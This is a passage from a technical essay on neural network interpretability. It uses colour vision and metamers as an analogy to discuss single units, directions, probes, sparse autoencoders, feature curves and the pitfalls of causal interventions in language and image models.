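Units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The second row is more worrying, because random directions produced convincing patterns as often as units did. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Different collections also occupy different regions of the space, so what the furthest sentences have in common differs between collections.

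Some patterns did hold across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 words occurred in each group. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of the combinations of unit and word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of combinations showed such a trend in all four collections, but if the collections were independent, chance would produce this in fewer than one in a million combinations.

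Labelling units by their effects may avoid the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies units that make a language model more likely to produce one specific next word. It argues that these units should behave more consistently than others because they predict the same word in any context. The examples that activated each unit most strongly came from at least two kinds of text, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the study did not examine weaker activations, where the label "A" failed in the example above.

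### Are directions easier to understand than units?

If one unit mixes several features, a direction across many units might separate them. Researchers have tested this by asking people to predict what activates a unit or a direction. In the standard test, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that hardly activate it, then chooses which of two new images also activates it strongly, so guessing would give a score of 50%. In 2023 Roland Zimmermann and colleagues reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and 80% for another, ViT-B/32.

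Participants achieved these scores partly by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32. They could learn from the other nine images what the unit did *not* respond to, and reject a new image that resembled them. ViT-B/32's original score is about 26 points above its baseline, compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

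*Local vs distributed representations* used the standard test to compare units with directions. For each of 80 units from 43 layers of ResNet-50, it found the 300 images that activated the unit most strongly. An algorithm then searched the unit's layer for directions that could account for the activations these images produced, and the experimenters chose the direction that was most often the strongest. Some participants saw images that strongly activated the unit, and others saw images that lay far along the direction.

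Participants did significantly better with directions in all three experiments, which together included results from 393 people. The advantage was larger in deeper layers. It remained in the second experiment, where elimination was harder because the weakly activating images came, as far as possible, from the same categories as the strongly activating ones.

I think this is fairly good evidence that directions produce more uniform sets of images, but weaker evidence that people understand directions better. The algorithm searches for patterns that many images share, so we should expect the images it selects to look alike. The paper describes its score as a measure of visual coherence and reports that matching the categories only partly worked.

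The paper also reports how much the score for the image's correct category fell when single units and directions were removed from the network. Removing a direction usually did more damage, which suggests that the network relied more on directions. But removing a direction can change many units at once, so this comparison may also be biased towards directions.

Klindt and colleagues also found that directions scored higher than units, but they used a computer measure of how similar the top images were instead of asking people to rate the directions. When they checked this measure against people's choices for units, the agreement was only moderate and was best in early layers, so they tested the directions in an early layer. Their result agrees with the human experiments but adds little evidence that people find directions easier to understand.

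### Single units in a face-recognition network

A face-recognition network has to identify people in photographs taken from different angles. Parde, Hill and colleagues studied one such network in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020). Its top layer describes each face with 512 units. They tested the network on about 22,000 images of 3,531 people, first using all the units and then using small random selections of them.

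The measure of identification was the probability that the network would respond more similarly to two images of the same person than to two images of different people. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Units used | Probability |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

So few units could do so well because their activations were almost uncorrelated. As a rough illustration, suppose each unit's activation could reliably sort faces into three groups. Two independent units would give 9 combinations, four would give 81, and sixteen would give about 43 million.

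On average, differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's activation. Chance would give about 16%, because there were only about six images per person. Parde and colleagues argue that a low activation also helps to identify a face, so it would be a mistake to call a unit a detector for the few people whose faces activate it most, as someone who recorded from it probably would.

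The person's gender accounted for less than half a per cent of the variation in a typical unit's activation, and the angle of the face accounted for even less. Recording from one unit would probably not reveal either. Yet predictions from all 512 units together were correct about gender for 91% of images and accurate to within about 7° for the angle. With 32 units, estimates of the angle were no better than chance.

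These units are more like cones than like the cat-and-car unit, because every face has an identity, a gender and an angle, and all three affect every activation to some extent. Parde and colleagues found directions across the 512 units that largely separated the three properties, although no single unit did.

### Why might single units still matter?

Parde and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect single units to be meaningful, because any set of perpendicular axes is computationally as good as any other. This is true if later stages only add and subtract the numbers, since a network can rotate the axes and compensate in the next step, but not if *f* acts on each unit separately.

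Suppose two units have totals of 3 and −3, and *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. Their activations are 3 and 0. If the network instead applied *f* to the sum and difference of the totals, 0 and 6, *f* would leave both unchanged, and we could recover 3 and −3 from them. The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes, which is a reason features might line up with individual units.

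The 768 numbers in the BERT study are not activations in this strict sense, because BERT doesn't apply a function like *f* to each of them separately. This makes it less surprising that they were no easier to label than random directions. The distinction mattered in Llama 3.1, where Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer numbers to account for a simple behaviour when they used the units' activations than when they used the layer's output, which consists of weighted sums of those activations.

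Researchers studied how a language model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They estimated how much each unit contributed to the choice, kept the highest-ranked units and fixed all the others at their average activations. With about 200 units, the model's preference for the correct verb was almost the same as with all of its more than 450,000 units. Many researchers had assumed that such a compact account would require extra networks, called sparse autoencoders, to find special directions in the activations. But 200 units are still a population, and the result doesn't show that we can interpret each one alone.

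Arora and colleagues also asked the model questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 units with a large influence and selected 23 with especially meaningful labels. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. Changing the activations of any group except one changed the model's top answer, usually as expected from the labels. Changing a single unit switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

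This is strong evidence that one unit can control a particular behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the unit's activation means elsewhere. Stimulating some individual L cones reliably makes people see red, but a response from one of these cones in ordinary vision doesn't mean that the light is red. Because the 23 units were chosen from 257, we also have little idea how many of the rest would be as easy to interpret.

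### Training networks to have clearer units

Another approach is to train a network so that its units are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few inputs and outputs. The smallest set of connections that could perform a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

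One task was to close quoted text with the right quotation mark, single or double. The model used two units in an early layer. The first was positive for both kinds of opening mark, and the second was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later stage used the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark. The two units resemble the L + M and L − M signals in colour vision.

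Gao and colleagues checked whether the parts they had labelled kept the same meaning across all the training text and found that only some did. On harder tasks, many concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. These networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, so this method is unlikely to produce a leading model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, carried out a stricter test on these and other networks. They tested labels for single weights rather than units, but their method shows what a good label has to do. They set a weight to zero, which usually makes the network's predictions slightly worse, and had a language model describe the places in the text where the weight mattered. The label passed if restoring the weight in only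 those places repaired at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repaired no more than 25%.

| Network | Labels that pass on the original text | On new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
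| Ordinary, trained on varied text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The percentages are of weights that are not zero.)

Sparse training helps, but even with it most labels failed the strictest test. The part of the test that restores the weight everywhere else is especially useful. If B were common, the label "A" would fail this part for the unit that responds to both A and B, because the unit would also matter in places the label leaves out.

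### A clear label can leave the activation ambiguous

If all the inputs that give a unit the same total share the property we care about, that unit alone is enough to identify the property. For example, one unit is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones, so its activation is enough to distinguish them, at least in the task where Gao and colleagues studied it. Univariance therefore doesn't by itself make single units uninterpretable, and we have to find out which inputs give each unit the same total.

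A unit's activation can leave important properties ambiguous even when the unit has a clear label. Klindt and colleagues note that image networks contain units that detect colour contrasts, much like cells in the visual system. "Red minus green" would be an accurate label for a unit that subtracts green from red, but the unit can give the same activation for different colours, just as an opponent cell that computes L − M can.

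Gao and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in how one of their models closed Python lists, which can contain other lists. The model had to write either one closing bracket or two. It detected each opening bracket, averaged the result over all the text so far, and used this average to measure how deeply the lists were nested. But the average also depends on the length of the text, so one opening bracket in 10 symbols gives the same value as two in 20.

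Once they understood this, they could predict how to fool the model. Making a nested list very long lowered the average, so the model wrote one bracket where it needed two. The same trick worked on ordinary networks of similar ability.

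## How can the activity of a whole layer be read, and what can mislead?

A layer's activations are a list of numbers, like the responses of the L, M and S cones, and comparing them recovers much of the information missing from any single one. But a layer of a language model can have thousands of units, and nobody has a complete list of the features it represents.

### What a direction keeps and what it leaves out

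A direction is a fixed set of ratios among activations, and the distance from the origin shows how strong the feature is. If a feature produces activations of 40 and 80 in two units, doubling its strength produces 80 and 160, which lie in the same direction but twice as far from the origin.

Many language models remove the distance before each step of their computation. They are transformers, networks in which a series of blocks works on one shared list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Each block rescales a copy of the list, computes something from the copy and adds the result to the original. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced a common way of rescaling, RMSNorm, which divides every number *x* in the list by the root mean square of the whole list:

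*x* / √(mean of all *x*²)

For (40, 80), the mean of the squares is 4,000 and its root is 63.2, so dividing by the root gives (0.63, 1.26). For (80, 160), the mean is 16,000 and the root is 126.5, which again gives (0.63, 1.26). The network then multiplies each number by a fixed factor learned in training, so the block's computation depends only on the ratios. Cone shares discard intensity in a similar way.

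A strong activation elsewhere in the layer also affects the result. If a third unit has an activation of 0, (40, 80, 0) becomes (0.77, 1.55, 0). If it has an activation of 400, the first two numbers fall to 0.17 and 0.34. Their ratio is still 1 to 2, but they have less than a quarter of their former effect on the block.

The size of the stream's activations matters again when the block adds its result, because the same addition changes the ratio between small activations more than between large ones. The rescaled copies of (40, 80) and (80, 160) are identical, so the block adds the same numbers to both pairs. If it adds (40, 0), the smaller pair becomes (80, 80), and the ratio of the first activation to the second rises from 0.5 to 1. The larger pair becomes (120, 160), and its ratio rises only to 0.75. Similarly, adding a fixed amount of white light changes the cone shares of a dim coloured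 light more than those of a bright one.

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that this weakens the later blocks of a deep network. The stream tends to grow as blocks add to it, but because of the rescaling, each block has to change the stream without information about its size. Measurements in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fit this account. In Llama 3.1 70B, the blocks' contributions relative to the size of the stream drop sharply near the middle of the network and recover only in the last few layers. Figliolia and Millidge also trained transformers that keep the size separate from the direction. These performed better than ordinary transformers, especially with many layers, although the new design changed several things at once.

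### Composition and superposition

A layer can represent more features than it has units. In 1989 Simon Thorpe illustrated the range between local and distributed codes with units that represent coloured shapes. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, reinterprets these examples. With four colours and four shapes, three of the possible codes are:

| Code | Units needed | What a green square activates |
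|---|---|---|
| One unit for each coloured shape | 16 | The "green square" unit |
| One unit for each colour and each shape | 8 | The "green" unit and the "square" unit |
| An arbitrary pattern for each coloured shape | 4 | For example, units 1, 3 and 4 |

Thorpe placed his codes on a single scale from local to distributed. Olah argues that the eight-unit and four-unit codes save units in different ways. The eight-unit code uses *composition*, in which colours and shapes are separate features that combine. The four-unit code uses *superposition*, in which there are more features than units, so features must share units.

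Both codes can be ambiguous when two objects are present. In the eight-unit code, a green square with a red circle activates the same units as a green circle with a red square. In the four-unit code, the two objects' patterns merge and may look like the pattern for a third object. A later unit that only adds up weighted inputs also can't pick out most colours from the four-unit code.

The number of features that can share a layer depends on how many are present at once. If units are either on or off, *m* units have 2^*m* possible patterns. A hundred features that can occur in any combination need 2^100 patterns, and therefore 100 units. If no more than two of them occur together, there are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 combinations, and 13 units have enough patterns (8,192). A real network would need more units, because later layers have to recover the features by fairly simple computations.

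Small networks learn to exploit rare features in this way. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes the experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained networks to compress many artificial features into fewer units and then reconstruct them. When most features were present most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, as a dog's head is from most photographs, the networks kept more features than they had units, but only if the reconstruction step included a non-linear function that replaced negative numbers with zero.

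The features' directions in these networks were not at right angles to each other. When directions are at right angles, strengthening one feature does not change the activations' component along the others. A layer with two units can have only two directions at right angles, so a third feature's direction must overlap with at least one of the others.

### Metamers inside a layer

Suppose three features share two units:

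| Feature | Activation of unit 1 per unit of strength | Activation of unit 2 per unit of strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If A and B are each present at strength 50, each unit's activation is 20 + 40 = 60. If C alone is present at strength 100, each activation is also 60. The two inputs are metamers for this layer, as yellow light and a mixture of green and red light are for the L and M cones. Many other combinations also give (60, 60), such as A and B at 30 with C at 40. Measuring the activations more precisely or comparing them would not distinguish these inputs, since both activations are 60 and their ratio is 1 in every case.

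To choose between these explanations, we have to assume how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, and that A and B always have a strength of 50 when present and C a strength of 100. C alone is then 99 times as likely as A and B together. But if B accompanied A half the time, C alone would be only about twice as likely. The usual assumption is that few features are active at once, and it can lead us to choose the wrong explanation for inputs where many are active.

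The same assumption would usually fail for lights. Sunlight and the light from most surfaces contain every visible wavelength, so the simplest explanation of an L/M ratio, a single wavelength, is nearly always wrong. For surfaces, a better assumption is that reflectance varies smoothly with wavelength.

A later layer that receives only these two activations can't distinguish the inputs either. If that layer treats (60, 60) as C, then reading the activations as C correctly predicts the network's output, even when this reading misidentifies an input that contained A and B.

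### Unknown features

The most important difference between colour matching and reading a network is how much we know beforehand. In colour matching, we know the sensitivity curves and the spectra of the primaries, so we only have to solve for three intensities. In a network, we usually don't know how many features there are, what they are or which direction each one has. It is as if we had recordings from thousands of types of cone and had to work out, from the recordings alone, both the cones' sensitivity curves and that wavelength exists.

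In a network, however, researchers can record every unit without noise, run as many inputs as they like and change any activation to see what happens. Most methods for reading a layer combine these abilities with an assumption about what features are like.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a layer's activations that predicts some property of the input. Researchers choose a property, label a set of inputs, record the activations and let an algorithm find the weights that best predict the labels. They then check the predictions on other inputs. For a layer with only A and B, the probe for A would be

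A = (2 × unit 2 − unit 1) / 1.2

The probe is exactly right for every mixture of A and B. But if an input contains C at a strength of 100, it gives (120 − 60)/1.2 = 50, although A is absent. A probe can therefore fail on inputs with features that were missing from the examples used to fit it.

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) used probes to look for colour in models trained only on text. They gave the models 8,521 colour descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages, and fitted probes to distinguish warm colours from cool ones. The best accuracy was 96.7%, in the sixth layer of Mistral 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell in later layers.

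This shows that the activations contain enough information to separate warm colours from cool ones, but the model may not represent warmth as a feature. Olah illustrates the problem using the 16-unit code for coloured shapes, where a probe for "red" would work perfectly by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and other red shapes, although the code has no feature for red. Similarly, if a language model's activations merely distinguished the words "red", "orange" and "blue", a probe could learn which of them the researchers had labelled warm, even if the category existed only in those labels.

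### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only properties researchers think to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is an extra network that finds directions without labelled examples. It learns a large set of directions and reproduces the layer's activations for each input as accurately as it can by adding up only a few of them. With directions for A, B and C, it would reproduce (60, 60) as 100 of C, because any other combination would need two or three directions. Researchers then label the directions much as they label units.

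Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one part of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 directions shared only about 30% of them. If the directions were the features the network uses, we would expect to find the same ones every time. A newer design that allows a fixed number of active directions was less consistent than an older one that penalises the total activation. They conclude that the directions are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the model's features.

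Colour matching has a harmless version of this problem. Two laboratories that use different primaries get different numbers for the same light, but a simple formula converts one set of numbers into the other. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that something similar is true of the directions that change between runs. Individual directions don't reappear reliably, but as a group they cover much the same part of activation space each time.

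The study also found that the stable directions carry most of the information needed to reproduce the activations and the model's predictions. Each unstable direction has little effect, and most respond to rare details of how text is written. The 30% figure therefore makes autoencoders look worse at explaining a model's main behaviour than they are. The instability is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that a model lacks a particular kind of feature, because a second run might find a direction that the first missed.

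Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that the directions were right, since every run might make the same mistake. For example, if A and B always occurred together with equal strength, an autoencoder would reliably find one direction, (0.6, 0.6), and we couldn't tell that it stood for two features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that we can't check whether an autoencoder has found the true concepts without already knowing them. It therefore treats agreement between runs as a minimum requirement that researchers can measure.

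### Features that form a curve

Some properties, such as hue, don't fit along a straight line. Small steps from red through yellow, green, blue and purple lead back to red. The days of the week also form a cycle, and several studies have found them arranged in a circle in the activations of language models.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations in layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day. They then reduced the activations to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through the seven points. The days lay in order around a loop.

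They then changed the activations step by step from one day's point to another's and recorded the model's answers. The most probable answer passed through the days in order when they moved along the curve. In a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day.

The jumps occur because the days are arranged in a circle. Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, three-sevenths of the way round, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where no day has much advantage over the others. Similarly, a mixture of red and blue-green light can look white because its point in the triangle of cone shares lies well inside the curve of hues.

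Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the model's answers departed from those it gives naturally. For weekdays, the score was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along straight lines. The curve has an advantage in this comparison because its path from Monday to Thursday passes through the points for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model should naturally answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". In a more convincing experiment, they worked in reverse, starting with a natural sequence of answers and using an algorithm to search for activations that would produce it. The resulting path followed the curve more closely than a straight line did.

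The method's main limitation is that researchers must know what to look for. A smooth curve can pass through any seven points, and without labels for the days, researchers would not know which activations to average. The method is therefore better at describing the shape of a known feature than at finding unknown ones.

### How do networks represent colour?

Researchers have looked for the colour circle in several kinds of network. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) used a model from OpenAI that turns text into 3,072 numbers. It reduced the numbers for colour names to three dimensions and found the colours in the order of the colour circle: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. The input was text, so this order must come from how people write about colours.

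However, the match with human colour vision is loose. Loyola and colleagues compared the similarities between activations for different colours with distances in CIELAB, a standard colour space in which distance roughly corresponds to perceived difference. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities, five text-only models peaked at only 0.20 to 0.26 in samples of 122 English descriptions, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. Descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched about four times as well as descriptions without one, such as "dull teal".

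Loyola and colleagues conclude that layers that match human colour vision better also do better on colour tasks. The evidence for this is weak. One model's scores correlated at 0.70 with its accuracy on warm and cool colours, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they tested were statistically significant. In four of the five models, the match in the small samples was best at or just after the input, before the model had done much computation, so the similarities may come mostly from the individual words.

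Networks that take in images have something closer to cones, since each pixel normally has three numbers, for red, green and blue. They therefore can't distinguish two surfaces that were metamers for the camera, unless something else in the picture shows that the surfaces differ.

What a network keeps of these three numbers seems to depend on its training. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) tested eleven image networks with 330 standard colour samples. They compared the activations with a model of colour naming that was based on a survey of 2,496 people and let a colour belong partly to several categories. They also removed the part of the agreement that CIELAB distances could explain. Two networks that had learned to fill in missing parts of images scored about 0.46, and none of the others scored above 0.28. This makes sense because filling in an image requires the right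 colours. But the networks differed in their training data and other respects, so the task may not be the only cause.

The ranking changed when Igali and Shamoi used photographs and probes. Networks trained to match images with text gave the most accurate readings of the main object's colour, but their readings of the background were 12 to 14 percentage points less accurate. Networks trained to fill in images were almost equally accurate for both and were the best for the background. A single score for "human-like colour" would not show this difference.

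In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied three models that answer questions about images. They showed each model shapes in 100 hues, evenly spaced on the HSV hue wheel used in computer graphics, and calculated an average direction for each hue. The directions formed a closed loop in which the greens were bunched together. The researchers suggest that language categories distorted the loop, but they leave the cause open. HSV steps are uneven to the human eye, and many neighbouring greens look nearly the same, so part of the bunching may reflect how similar the colours look.

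The loop helps predict how confident the models are. When they chose which of several squares was closest in colour to a target, their confidence correlated more strongly with the similarity between the directions (0.78 to 0.84) than with the distance between hues in HSV (0.60 to 0.66).

Overlapping directions were also associated with mistakes about combinations of colour and shape. Savietto and colleagues asked models whether a picture of up to 40 shapes contained, for example, a purple heart. The models missed the heart more often when the other shapes had directions similar to the heart's. When there was no purple heart, purple stars and blue hearts made the models more likely to report one. The eight-unit code for coloured shapes has the same weakness, because a purple star and a blue heart together activate both the "purple" and "heart" units.

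### Metamers for a whole network

We can also look for different images that produce nearly the same activations in a network, just as we look for different lights that produce the same cone responses. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes such images, called *model metamers*, which Jenelle Feather and colleagues introduced in 2023. Feather's team recorded the activations that an ordinary image produced in one layer of a network, then used an algorithm to adjust a second image until its activations nearly matched. People tried to sort the resulting images into 16 categories.

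Metamers for early layers were still fairly recognisable. Those for late layers looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than by guessing, although they produced almost the same activations in the network as the original images. Similar experiments with recorded words gave the same result. Feather and colleagues also tried changing how the networks were trained. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, improved recognition the most, but people still could not fully recognise the metamers.

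Late layers can be expected to have metamers, because a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers and a layer with 2,048 units can't keep them all. The differences that networks discard are more surprising. Two lights that match for one person usually match, at least roughly, for others, because people's cones are similar. But an image that produces the same response in a network as a picture of a dog may be unrecognisable to a person.

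Later studies suggest that the noisy appearance of metamers depends partly on how researchers search for them. A huge number of images give a layer nearly the same activations, and a search algorithm returns only one. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for images far from the original. For late layers of ordinary networks, these were much easier to recognise than metamers. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), late-layer metamers for one network were still unrecognisable, but images that matched the activations of several networks at once could look natural. Much of a metamer's strangeness is therefore specific to one network.

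Because of metamers, a label for a direction may be accurate only for some kinds of input. If activations along a direction always indicate a dog in ordinary photographs, the label "dog" is accurate for photographs, but an image that looks like noise can produce the same activations. Similarly, an L/M ratio of 2 indicates yellow light only if we know that the light has a single wavelength.

### Is the information used?

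A probe shows what someone could work out from the activations. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Savietto and colleagues did this with 60 photographs of objects in six colours. They removed each activation's component along the direction for the object's colour and added an equal amount along the direction for another colour. They then asked the model what colour the object was. After one such change, the model described a red rose as blue but otherwise described it normally.

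The results depended heavily on how they had found the directions:

| Source of the direction | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Average activations for each colour | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

(The percentages show how often the model reported the new colour.)

Savietto and colleagues attribute the failures to probes learning shortcuts that separate the training examples but that the model doesn't use. The example with features A and B suggests a further reason. The probe for A doubles unit 2 and subtracts unit 1, so its direction is (−1, 2). Adding (−1, 2) to the activations adds 4.2 of A but also removes 3.3 of B. To add A alone, we have to move along (0.4, 0.8), which we could find by comparing average activations with and without A, as long as B was equally common in both groups. The best direction for reading a feature can therefore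 be a poor one for changing it, so the network may still be using the information even when a change along the probe's direction has no effect.

As with single units, if changing the activity along a direction has the expected effect, this shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the network normally relies on it. A stronger test is to also remove the direction and check whether the network can still do the task. Even this test can miss a direction the network relies on, because the network may hold the same information along other directions.

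Researchers should also check that nothing else changes. Savietto and colleagues applied a strict version of this test to pictures with several coloured shapes. Each model had to report the new shape, stop reporting the old one and leave another shape in the picture unaffected. With average activations, this worked in 78.1% of cases for Qwen and 75.3% for Gemma, but only 35.9% for InternVL.

### Activations that no input produces

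Changing activations can also push them outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If we take the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both of which are natural, we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin.

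Grant and colleagues tested three common methods, including one that uses sparse autoencoders, and found that all three moved activations away from the natural range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers. For example, a later unit that adds two activations gives the same result if one rises by 10 and the other falls by 10.

The problem is more serious if the intervention activates a part of the network that is normally silent. Suppose the activations of two units never add up to more than 120 for any ordinary input, and a later unit turns on only when the sum exceeds 130. An intervention that raises the sum to 160 turns this unit on. If the unit happens to make the researchers' expected answer more likely, the experiment seems to confirm their explanation, even though the network never produces the answer that way without the intervention. This is a realistic worry because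 some published experiments multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15. In a transformer, such a large change also shrinks the other signals in the stream when the next block rescales it.

An unnatural pattern of activity can still produce a familiar result. For example, people described olo as blue-green even though its cone ratio is unnatural. A sensible output is not good evidence that the activations were natural, so researchers have to compare the activations themselves.

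*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) made this comparison while studying how a language model states its confidence in an answer. It measured the cosine similarity between the original and altered activations, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. All the similarities were above 0.99, and the lengths changed by at most about 10%. The paper describes both as well within natural variation. The lengths support this, but the middle 90% of natural similarities lay between 0.997 and 1, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. A high overall similarity also doesn't rule out a small change in a direction that never varies naturally.

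The paper's second comparison is more persuasive. Equally large changes at other positions in the text did not have the same effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. However, the change at the one effective position could still have produced the result by activating a normally inactive pathway.
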